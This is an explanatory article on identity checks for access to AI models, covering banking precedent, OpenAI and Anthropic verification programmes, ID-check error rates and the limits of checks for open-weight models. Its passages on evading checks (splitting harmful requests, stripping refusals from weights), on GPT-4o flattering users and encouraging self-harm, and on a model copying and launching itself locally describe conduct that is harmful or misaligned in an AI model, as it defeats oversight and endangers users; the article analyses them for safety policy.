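# The limits of know-your-customer checks for AI models: downloadable models, state actors, privacy and exclusion

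## What is a know-your-customer check, and what must hold for it to work on AI?

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a provider establishes who a customer is, judges the risk of dealing with them, and decides what they may use. Banks have run such checks for decades, and some AI companies now ask for a government ID, a selfie or proof of employment before they open their most capable models to certain users. These companies want to keep dangerous abilities, such as writing working attacks on software, away from people who would misuse them, while still offering them to people with a good reason to want them. AI differs from banking, though, in that anyone can download some powerful models and run them without going through a company.

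### From banks to AI companies

In the United States, the practice goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to the *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the act, banks had to identify the people carrying out transactions, keep records, and report cash transactions above $10,000. Later laws added reports of suspicious activity, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 tightened customer identification. Bank supervisors from several countries had already agreed in the Basel Committee's *Prevention of Criminal Use of the Banking System* (1988) that banks should make reasonable efforts to learn every customer's true identity and refuse significant business to anyone who fails to show evidence of it.

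In December 1998 the FDIC, a US bank regulator, proposed to make "Know Your Customer" programmes compulsory at the banks it supervised. According to the FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999), the agency received 254,394 comments, 105 of them in favour, and dropped the plan the following March. Most of the objectors were private citizens who saw the rule as an invasion of privacy. Some added that it would not stop money laundering. People now raise both objections to checks on AI users.

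A full check has six steps: identify the customer, verify their identity, assess the risk, monitor what they do, report anything suspicious, and refuse or cut off service where necessary. Users mostly notice the verification. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards agency wrote for federal services, divide the work on identity into three parts. Resolution establishes that the claimed identity matches one real person. Validation confirms that the evidence, such as a passport, is genuine and accurate. Verification, in NIST's narrow sense, confirms that the person holding the passport is the person the state issued it to. This can be done by matching a selfie to the passport photo, often together with a liveness check, which tests whether the selfie comes from a real person at the camera.

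An ID upload and a selfie therefore cover only the first two of the six steps. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, describes how AI companies could do the rest in an explainer on customer due diligence, the banking term for a closely related practice. A company could ask customers what they plan to do and for evidence that they use high-risk capabilities responsibly. It could then work out what would look suspicious from a customer of that kind, monitor the model's inputs and outputs for it, and report it to law enforcement. BlueDot wrote that no such scheme existed, but OpenAI has since begun vetting users for cybersecurity work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind's safety researchers, suggests similar checks for models with dangerous capabilities, including government-issued ID, searches of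 terrorist lists and news reports, and a review of the user's past queries.

### Four questions that a check can answer, or fail to

A know-your-customer (KYC) check involves at least four questions: whether the customer is a real person, who they are, whether they are eligible, and what they intend. People often talk about KYC as if these were a single question.

A provider can check that a customer is a distinct person without learning who that person is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that lets people prove they are human and reveal nothing more. An issuer, perhaps a government, gives each person at most one. The holder uses a separate pseudonym with each online service, and neither the issuer nor other services can trace it. A service can therefore ban a person by banning the pseudonym, without learning the person's name.

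Confirming a customer's identity does not establish that she is eligible for access. A passport shows its holder's identity and citizenship, but not whether she works in a virology laboratory. NIST's identity rules do not cover decisions about suitability or entitlement. For companies that make DNA to order, Shah and colleagues note, US guidance recommends confirming that a customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community, which takes evidence of work and affiliation as well as an ID.

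Documents cannot prove a customer's intent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling the computing power behind AI, defines KYC as verifying the "identity and intent" of clients, which misleadingly combines two separate questions. By contrast, the Basel Committee accepted in 1988 that banks may have no means of knowing whether a transaction forms part of a crime. A provider can ask customers to state their purpose, but a dishonest customer will give a false one. Shah and colleagues address this by separating a "user policy" (is this person who they claim to be, and trustworthy?) from a "use case policy" (is this purpose acceptable?), and by monitoring over time whether the queries fit the stated purpose. The provider therefore infers intent from behaviour, mostly after it has granted access.

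### Where in the chain a check could sit

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how it responds. Only the developer and its hosting partners hold the weights of a closed model. Users get hosted access, meaning that they send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) and a company's servers send back the answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. In local deployment, users run a model on hardware they control, so no provider sees their requests. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond Release* that locally hosted models are hard or impossible to monitor.

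Many people use open-weight models on somebody else's servers, where the host could check who they are. Running a model on one's own hardware can be expensive. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the graphics processors needed to run the full DeepSeek v3, a leading open-weight model of early 2025, cost at least $256,000, not including servers. But they also found that a smaller, related model with 8 billion parameters could run on a personal computer. Its developers made it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

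The AI supply chain runs roughly from chip makers to data centres, model developers, hosts or resellers, and users. Each supplier in the chain can check the customer it supplies.

| Point of the check | What the supplier could learn | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Whether the buyer's business fits the declared use | Shell companies; later users of the chips |
| Data centre | Who rents large amounts of computing power | Small models; individual requests to a hosted model |
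| Model developer | Who holds an account for its own service | Users of published weights; users behind a reseller |
| Host or reseller | Who its direct customers are | Users who go to another host or run the model at home |
| User's own machine | Nothing, since nobody supplies the answers | Everything |

For hardware, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers compare customers' declared uses with official business records, but acknowledges that shell companies can evade this check. For cloud computing, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checking only the biggest customers, and acknowledged that this would miss harmful models that need little computing power. Such checks are harder to apply to everyday use of AI. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that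 a cloud company renting out machines for training deals with large, identifiable customers and long jobs, whereas a company answering requests handles a very large number of small ones, many of them generated by other programs.

OpenAI warns in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may know less about who is using its models, and for what purpose, when customers reach them through third-party platforms.

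### The case for checking

Suppose a stranger asks a model to write a working exploit for a recently published software flaw. The stranger might be a defender testing whether a patch holds or an attacker planning to break into a system. Both can phrase the request identically, so a company that sees only the words must either refuse both or help both.

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the responses of OpenAI's models change when the company knows more about the user. OpenAI asked its model for an exploit of a flaw in the web framework React at different levels of access. On an ordinary account, the model declined and offered a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. For a verified defender, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to run it on. When OpenAI then asked it to use the exploit on a live target, the model declined even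 for the verified defender. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group under stronger verification, carried out that request.

The most persuasive argument for KYC is that it can widen access. If a company can't tell users apart, it has to apply the same level of caution to everybody. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: restricting a capability may cut legitimate use more than misuse. They think restrictions are justified where the potential harm is high, other measures fall short, and a targeted way to intervene exists. A KYC check is an attempt at targeting, and it need not affect most users. One design that Shah and colleagues discuss lets everyone use the same model and requires permission only when a request touches a dangerous capability. Another keeps the capability in a separate model for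 users who have passed review. OpenAI, which also gains customers by widening access, said in April 2026 that it was extending its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

Checks also make bans last. A banned user can return within minutes if signing up takes only an email address, but returning is harder if it takes a new passport and a matching face. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) counts this among the benefits of KYC, since virologists could work with sensitive capabilities while a provider could withdraw access from anyone caught trying to break the safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm). A lasting ban requires only that each person can enrol once, which is possible without a name, as the personhood credentials of Adler and colleagues illustrate.

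Accountability requires knowing who the user is. If an attack happens, a verified account gives investigators somewhere to start, and knowing this may deter some users, though how many is uncertain. Among the experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several expected KYC to reduce deliberate misuse, particularly by less sophisticated people, and multiple experts thought it better suited to concrete dangers such as biological weapons than to diffuse ones such as bias. Many doubted its overall effectiveness, citing locally run models, state actors, privacy and the exclusion of some users. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its vetted cyber programme, that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with its other safeguards.

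### Five conditions

The stranger may want to use the exploit to break into a company's network. A KYC check can stop him, or at least slow him down, only if five things hold.

1. **Somebody controls access and can refuse it.** If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can withhold the answer. If the stranger has downloaded the weights, his request never reaches anyone who could turn it down. He can also retrain the model to drop its refusals, which Shah and colleagues describe as easy for anyone who holds the weights. A better ID check makes no difference here.

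2. **The identity shown is real and belongs to the person showing it.** The stranger may send in a forged driving licence or a stolen passport scan. NIST grades checks by what they can withstand. Its lowest level aims at automated mass sign-ups and invented identities, and its middle level at basic forgery and theft as well. Protection against advanced forgery comes only at the top level, where the applicant must appear on site before a trained agent. A check through a phone camera cannot reach that level.

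3. **The person checked is the person who uses the model.** Here the documents are genuine and the selfie is live, but they belong to a student whom the stranger has paid to open the account. Or he buys access from a reseller who has pooled many accounts. Nothing at the moment of enrolment would look wrong. Banks therefore watch for changes in account ownership and sudden jumps in activity, and Shah and colleagues recommend that AI companies watch for similar signs and penalise customers who let others into their accounts.

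4. **Knowing the identity helps to detect or deter misuse.** Say the stranger signs up under his own name. If he has no record and appears on no list, the name alone reveals nothing about his plan. It becomes useful once the company connects it with what he does. Bank customers used to split large cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting line, until Congress made the splitting itself a crime. An attacker can likewise break a harmful request into many harmless-looking ones, and a company that ties them all to one person has a better chance of seeing the whole, provided it keeps the records and looks at them. Deterrence depends on where he lives: a name on file is a weak threat to someone whom no police force will arrest.

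5. **A refused user has no adequate substitute.** The stranger may switch to a company that does not check, to an open-weight model, or to a criminal forum. If the substitute does the job equally well, the check has cost legitimate users time and privacy and prevented nothing. If it is worse, so that the attack takes months or fails more often, the check has achieved something even though the stranger never stopped trying. The size of the gap between checked and unchecked models matters here, and it changes with every release.

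An attacker can get through by breaking just one of these conditions, and different attackers can break different ones. A teenager with a grudge may not know how to rent an identity or set up a large model, but an intelligence service can do both. BlueDot Impact contrasts a genuine security firm, which should get help finding holes in a bank's systems, with an unknown entity based in North Korea, which should not. It is easy to refuse the unknown entity but harder to detect a North Korean operator posing as the security firm. Ansari's ratings of twenty ways to govern AI models in use also depended on the attacker's capability. Fifteen already had a commercial technical basis, but that readiness held only against users of low to medium capability and when the host was willing to cooperate. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

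## Which AI companies check identity, and how do the checks work?

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask some users for a government ID and use Persona, an identity-verification company, to check it. Users may have to verify their identity because their account looks suspicious or because they want something that ordinary accounts lack. Chinese law requires providers to authenticate their users in general, though a phone number can be enough.

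### From the photo of a passport to a decision

A remote check starts with a photo of the identity document. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need the physical passport, driving licence or national identity card in hand, and scans, screenshots and digital licences are not accepted. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* contains much the same rules. The likely reason is that editing an image file is easier than forging a card.

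Software then examines the photo for signs of forgery. It might compare the layout with that of genuine cards from the same issuer, or check whether the printed date of birth matches the one in the barcode.

Next the user takes a selfie for the face match and the liveness check. Passive liveness checks analyse a picture the user has already taken, while active ones require the user to blink or move her head (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*). A thief who shows a stolen passport and his own face should fail the face match. If he holds up a photo of the passport's owner instead, the faces will match and only the liveness check can catch him.

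A provider can still turn away a user who has shown that she holds a genuine document in her own name, for example after screening her name against sanctions lists. When a business applies, OpenAI may compare its details with registration and tax records and run what it calls "compliance or risk screening". For individuals who want its cybersecurity tools, OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

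A user can lose her account even after passing the check. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed several reasons for bans after verification, including being under 18 and signing up from an unsupported location. In October 2026 a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, which Anthropic supports, complained that the company had suspended his account right after he verified with his Russian passport. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*, which covers this and similar complaints, does not establish why the accounts were banned.

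### How often the checks go wrong

An identity check can let through a forged document or an impostor (a false acceptance) or turn away a genuine person with a genuine document (a false rejection). Vendors can usually reduce one kind of error by tolerating more of the other, so neither error rate means much alone.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the most detailed independent tests, at a facility in Maryland, and assesses each part of the check separately. In the first round, described in Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, DHS tested 12 document systems on 1,000 genuine state ID cards and 1,000 fakes. It also recruited 660 people for the liveness tests and made more than 1,200 attempts to fool the systems. A second round followed in 2025. DHS set a minimum standard, or threshold, and a stricter goal for each part.

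| Part of the check (2025 round) | Systems tested | Met the standard for stopping attacks | Met the standard for accepting genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document authenticity | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Face match | 16 | 7, against impostors who resembled the victim demographically | At least 10 |
| Liveness, active | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Liveness, passive | 12 | 1 | 8 |

Document checks were the weakest part, and only one of the seven systems met the standard for both accepting genuine cards and rejecting fakes. One system wrongly rejected only 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and accepted over 10% of fakes, so a fake was at least three times as likely to pass as a genuine card.

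Face matching worked much better. The best systems wrongly matched random strangers in fewer than one in 10,000 comparisons. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's error rate rose elevenfold when impostors were from a similar demographic group. Three systems also failed to match more than half of genuine users to their own documents.

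Results in the DHS liveness tests varied widely. The best passive system missed 1.7% of attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly more than DHS allows. DHS anonymised the systems, so none of these figures can be attributed to Persona.

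Liveness systems also perform better in laboratory conditions than in ordinary use. Howard and colleagues, who include a DHS official, had 634 volunteers take selfies on three phone models and tested the pictures on nine commercial passive liveness systems. Seven of the nine kept false rejections below 3% on every phone when staff guided the volunteers in office lighting. Only four did when an app took the picture automatically without staff help, and only one did in near-darkness. The system most sensitive to lighting rejected almost no genuine iPhone users in the office but 66% in near-darkness. Anthropic's advice to retake a failed photo in better lighting therefore seems sound.

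A user must pass every check, so small error rates add up. If the document test, the liveness check and the face match each wrongly reject 5% of genuine users, independently of one another, about 14% of genuine users will fail at the first attempt (1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which the General Services Administration, a US government agency, had 3,991 people photograph their ID and face with their own phones for five commercial products. Four of the products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of participants, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. (Some groups fared worse than others with some products, as a later section discusses.) Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again as a real customer would. Retries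 would presumably lower these rates.

Extra stages do not add security in the same way, because an attacker can choose a method that gets him past some of them easily. Someone with a forged licence that carries his own photo can give a live selfie that matches it, so he only has to beat the document test. He would have about a one-in-seven chance against the system that accepted 13.8% of fakes. If he could try three different forgeries and the results were independent, his chance would rise to 36%. Allowing retries therefore helps attackers as well as honest users, unless the provider notices the pattern.

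A failed check is also weak evidence of bad intent. If 10,000 people apply and ten of them are forgers, a product with a false rejection rate of 10.5% will reject roughly 1,050 honest people. Even if it also rejects all ten forgers, they will be less than 1% of those rejected. Honest users who are rejected need a way to appeal. Anthropic allows several attempts and then invites users to contact its staff, who can look at the records. OpenAI may offer a retry or an appeal, depending on the programme, but its support staff cannot override or explain a result. People who fail keep the access they already had.

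### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started with developers, introducing ID checks in April 2025 for organisations that use its models through the API. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, so a banned developer who wanted to return under a new organisation had to wait or find somebody else's ID. OpenAI said it added the checks because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its rules. It has since tightened the limit. As of November 2026, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and those who try to verify more may be blocked. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew that relying on such a "front-door lock" alone gives a false sense of security, since criminals can hijack a verified account. Litan also pointed out that OpenAI was verifying organisations, not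 the individuals inside them.

Checks for dangerous capabilities came later. On 5 February, OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its restrictions had hindered honest security work, and proposed to relax them for people it had verified. By April it was offering vetted users a more permissive model, GPT‑5.4‑Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who may use them.

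The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says that before starting the identity check, they must be at least 18, have a paid plan, and protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a small device holding a login secret that nobody can copy off it. Passing the check does not guarantee approval. OpenAI may have had trouble getting existing members to adopt the keys, since it postponed their deadline twice, from 1 June 2026 to 1 September and then to 1 October.

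The key helps ensure that the person logging in is the one who passed the ID check, because a thief who has stolen the password cannot get in without the key. The user can still lend the key to someone else, and a later section describes people who do this for money.

Individuals get surprisingly little extra access in return for these checks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) gives the results of a benchmark that OpenAI built to measure how often its models carry out advanced cybersecurity requests. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them in its ordinary version and 2% with Blue access, while GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which is available at the Red level, completed 95%. The benchmark understates Blue's value, because Blue is meant for more routine defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. But Blue members also face the standard restrictions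 on OpenAI's newest models, including GPT‑6.2 Astra. OpenAI evidently does not consider a passport and a selfie enough for access to its most dangerous tools. It reserves Red for approved organisations, with a few exceptions, and its strongest cyber model, GPT‑6 Cyber, requires a further approval and accepts API requests only from internet addresses registered in advance.

OpenAI's verification process has also failed at least once. The company had to remove an unspecified number of individual Blue members and ask them to reapply after it found a fault in the process. It apologised but did not explain what the fault was or whether it had wrongly admitted anyone.

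### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic's first major step was to restrict access based on company ownership. Its terms already barred use from certain countries, including China, but firms from those countries kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, dated 4 September 2025, extended the ban to any organisation controlled from an unsupported region through its ownership, wherever it operates, including firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that such owners can face legal orders to share data or help intelligence services, and that they might use its models for distillation.

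An ID check does little to enforce this rule, because an employee's passport doesn't show who owns her employer. By August 2026, Anthropic had added business checks, in which it asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. It can use these to look up the organisation in an official register, but the register may list only the immediate owner, which may be another company.

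Anthropic began asking selected individuals for an ID and a selfie in the first half of 2026. It updated its privacy policy, effective 8 July, to cover passport or licence scans, selfies and a template of the user's facial geometry. In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson described the measure as a way for a small number of users with flagged accounts to appeal instead of losing access. The company's help page also mentions prompts for "certain capabilities" and "routine platform integrity checks", so a user who has done nothing unusual may have to verify too.

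For cybersecurity, Anthropic initially gave access to far fewer users than OpenAI did. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic has since divided that scheme into three levels: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Organisations on its API or enterprise plan can apply for any level, while Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers can apply only for Defense, the lowest.

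The scheme also covers people who use Anthropic's models through another company's coding tool or app, if that product participates. They can link their account there to an Anthropic profile and apply to Anthropic directly for verification. Anthropic can then know who is behind a request as well as which platform passed it on. It does not offer Specialized Access by this route.

### Whom to check

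A provider could check everyone, only the accounts it finds suspicious, or only people who want a sensitive capability. At a false rejection rate of 10.5%, checking a million honest users would turn away 105,000 of them at the first attempt. If the provider checked only the one in a thousand whose accounts it flagged as suspicious, it would turn away about 105. The advantage of checking everyone is that malicious users can't avoid the check by behaving normally.

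Checks on flagged accounts depend on the quality of the flags, and they come after the user has had access. An attacker whose requests look harmless will never be checked. OpenAI's age checks also work by flagging. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), OpenAI has used a model since January 2026 that estimates from a user's behaviour whether they are a minor, and adults it misjudges can correct the error with an ID and a selfie. OpenAI then learns only that the user is an adult. The company also occasionally asks users for an ID to confirm that they are eligible, and it makes no exceptions, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

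Checks for sensitive capabilities happen before access and don't affect most users, so they best suit the case in the previous section, where knowing the user lets a company offer more. They depend on the provider recognising which requests are dangerous. An attacker who can get what he needs from an ordinary account, for instance by splitting up the task, has no reason to apply.

Providers often check a corporate customer as an organisation and let it decide which employees get access. OpenAI does this for Daybreak, where an administrator switches the programme on for particular staff or projects. Microsoft and Google also give business customers controls over who may use their AI services, as IT Brew noted in 2025. These controls help a customer manage its own staff, but the provider cannot learn from them whether the customer is trustworthy.

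### Legal duties

China has the clearest legal duty to identify users. Its rules on "deep synthesis", a category that includes software for generating text, images and video, have applied since January 2023. They require providers to verify users' real identities, for example by mobile phone or identity card number, and forbid them to let unverified users publish content through the service. A phone number can identify a user because Chinese operators register SIM cards under real names. This check is lighter than Persona's, with no selfie or liveness test, but it covers far more people.

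In Europe and the United States, the pressure on providers mostly concerns children. Huxiu cites age-verification duties in more than 25 US states, EU demands for technical age checks, and a British requirement for "highly effective" ones, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue. A provider can meet such a duty without learning anyone's name, because it only needs to know whether the user is old enough. Anthropic gives "legal obligations" as one reason for its identity checks, and OpenAI also refers to compliance, but neither company's help pages name a law that requires it to see a user's passport. Both companies present the vetting for their cybersecurity programmes as their own safety policy, which they could change or drop.

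## Why can't an identity check follow a model that people download?

The first of the five conditions, that somebody controls access and can refuse it, holds for an open-weight model only until the first download. The developer can ask people who they are before they download the file, but anyone who has the file can run it or pass it on without needing permission.

### One model, from upload to offline use

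In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It put the weights on Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing AI models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). That licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the weights. Before the upload, Meta could have refused everyone access or offered the model only through its own servers.

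Both the developer and the website hosting a model could ask for identification before a download and refuse people, but they often don't. Hugging Face sets quotas for anonymous visitors by internet address, which implies that people can download unrestricted files without an account. In September 2025, the quota was 3,000 file requests every five minutes, far more than anyone needs to download one model.

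The downloader now has a perfect copy, which she can put on a USB drive for a colleague or upload somewhere else. Only she could ask the next person for ID, and she has little reason to. The licence and documentation may go with the copy, but any record of who downloaded the original stays with the website. One Hugging Face user has uploaded a model called Optime-30B with Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) attached, so the documentation still credits Meta although the name on the page has changed.

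Many home users find the original file too big, so they download a converted version that stores each parameter with fewer bits. Meta published some of these itself, and Unsloth, a company that specialises in such conversions, published another called *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*. Whoever publishes a converted version decides who may download it, so if Meta had required a form on its own page, other publishers' pages would not have included it. The converted file also differs from the original, so a website that looked only for exact duplicates would miss it.

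Finally, the user opens the file in a free program such as llama.cpp, which runs the model on her own computer. The model works without an internet connection, as WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains, so nobody else is involved who could ask her for ID. The setup also takes less skill than it once did. In a Hugging Face demonstration, Muse Glimmer, connected to agent software, found a compressed version of itself online, started it on the local machine and tested that it worked.

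In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed, hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month in early 2026. Deleting the official page would have made the model harder to find, which might matter for casual users, but every existing copy would have kept working.

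If OpenAI catches a customer planning a crime, it can close the account and give its records to the police. If the customer runs a downloaded model instead, there may be a record that someone at a certain internet address downloaded the file, as millions of others may have, but any record of the requests is on the customer's own disk. The developer also can't rely on the safeguards it built into the model, because people can remove them from published weights. Cointelegraph's *AI guardrail removals raise questions over limits of open-source model regulation* (2026) reports that the Financial Times and the AI security company Alice confirmed this in May 2026 by testing models from Meta and Google.

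### How much computer a model needs

Having the file is not the same as being able to run it. The main obstacle is memory, since a computer has to hold all the weights to run the model at a reasonable speed. The space they take up is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, Muse Glimmer's 30 billion parameters take up 60 GB. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts this to 15 GB but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. A model with one trillion parameters needs about 500 GB at 4 bits.

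The computer also needs working memory, which Solaiman and colleagues estimate at about 20% of the size of the weights, though long documents can require more. Muse Glimmer therefore needs about 18 GB in total at 4 bits. InfoQ (2026) recommends 24 to 32 GB, which a high-end Mac or a PC with one top gaming card can provide. At 16 bits, the model needs an estimated 72 GB, which is consistent with Hugging Face's advice to use a data-centre card with 80 GB.

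| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | With 20% working memory | What can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | 5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | 30 billion | 15 GB | 18 GB | A high-end laptop or gaming PC |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | 816 billion | 408 GB | 490 GB | Two linked Mac Studio desktops |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 1,680 GB | A server with eight of the newest data-centre chips |

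Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, but Meta says that two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each can run it together, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). By the formula, their combined memory is plenty at 4 bits per parameter and barely enough at 8. These desktop computers are expensive, but a small firm or a keen individual can buy them in a shop. All the parameters have to be in memory, but the model uses only 42 billion of them for each token (the word or fragment of a word that it produces at each step), so the amount of calculation is closer to that of a much smaller model.

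Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is too expensive for almost any private person to run on their own hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model trained to work with 4-bit weights, so users can't shrink it much further without losing quality. The download is 1.56 TB, according to Yotta Labs (2026). That is somewhat more than the formula gives, presumably because the format stores some extra scaling numbers and keeps parts of the model at higher precision. With working memory, the model would fill 14 of the 141 GB cards that Solaiman and colleagues priced at $32,000 each in early 2025, or about $450,000 before the cost of servers. NVIDIA (2026) tested the model on eight of its newer chips, which have more memory. Yotta Labs reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but I read that as advice for serving many users quickly, not as the minimum for one user.

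Nobody can stop a hobbyist from running a 30-billion-parameter model at home, or even know about it. To use the largest models, most people still depend on a company that could refuse them, either a host that runs the model or a cloud provider that rents them a server to install it on. The cloud provider requires an account, so it knows who is paying, but usually not what they ask the model. A state or a well-funded criminal group can buy the hardware and avoid both kinds of company.

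### Forms, licences and the LLaMA leak

Developers have tried to control who gets their weights. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model that only approved researchers could download. Meta said it would review applications from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories case by case. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so there is no central server to switch off. Vice reported in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that a member of the web forum 4chan had posted the link. Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, but the torrent had already made the model available to anyone.

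That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta in a U.S. Senate letter (2023) how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria. They called the leak predictable, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the file on. The chance that at least one does is 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). To keep it below 5%, each person's chance of leaking would have to be less than about one in 20,000. An ID check might make people more careful, but it can't come close to ensuring that. Hackers who stole a closed model's weights could spread them in the same way, which a later section discusses in connection with states.

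Developers still restrict some downloads, usually through Hugging Face. Users must log in and request access to a "gated" model, according to Dell Enterprise Hub's *Documentation*. Approval is automatic by default. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, which covers gates for several models at once, states that any user gets access after agreeing to share contact information. The owner can switch to manual review and accept or reject each person. The owner can also revoke access later, but this doesn't delete files already downloaded.

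Owners can add their own questions and tick boxes to the form, a feature that Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes for datasets. Unless the owner checks the applicant's answers, the form records only a claimed identity, so it falls short of even the lowest level of check that banks or OpenAI would recognise.

Meta reviews requests for its Llama models, which can take a few days, according to Meta's *Getting the models*. Such reviews do lead to rejections. In 2026 a user who gave the Harbin Institute of Technology in China as an affiliation posted a *Request for reconsideration of gated model access* after being denied access to one of Meta's image models. The user wanted the model for academic research on robots and asked whether Meta needed more information. A dishonest applicant could have claimed a different affiliation or looked for a copy that didn't require approval.

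Developers can also set limits through licences. According to *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, many open-weight licences have custom terms on commercial use, acceptable purposes and redistribution. These terms influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to lose. But to enforce them, a developer has to know about a breach and find the person responsible, and it can do neither when someone runs the model privately.

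Gates still give developers a list of people to contact about a flaw, and proof that each of them accepted the licence. They may also deter people who are merely curious. But a gate only delays a determined person seeking a dangerous capability, in LLaMA's case by about a week.

### Hosts that could check, and hosts that don't have to

For people who pay a host to run an open-weight model, a KYC check could work much as it does at OpenAI.

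A company that hosts a downloadable model has no monopoly on it. Mint names seven services that offered Muse Spark Open at its launch, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq. They all provide the same model, so they compete on price, speed and convenience. If one introduced an identity check, it would lose the customers who didn't want to show a passport and some honest customers whom the check wrongly rejected. Those customers could switch to a competitor for the same model that day.

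The developer of a closed model can require hosts to check their customers, because a host needs the developer's permission to offer the model. If an open-weight model has a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, a host needs only the file. A developer could write a custom licence that requires customer checks, and it would have a better chance of enforcing this against commercial hosts than against private users, since hosts advertise. But the requirement would also give hosts a reason to choose a rival's model.

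OpenRouter, an intermediary also on Mint's list, passes its customers' requests on to other companies that run the models. Those companies may know only that the requests came from OpenRouter.

Checks by hosts would matter most for models like Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves. If every host and cloud provider checked its customers, a person without half a million dollars would have trouble evading the checks. For Muse Glimmer, the checks would achieve very little, because a refused customer could download the model and run it on a gaming PC. A later section discusses whether governments could make all hosts check.

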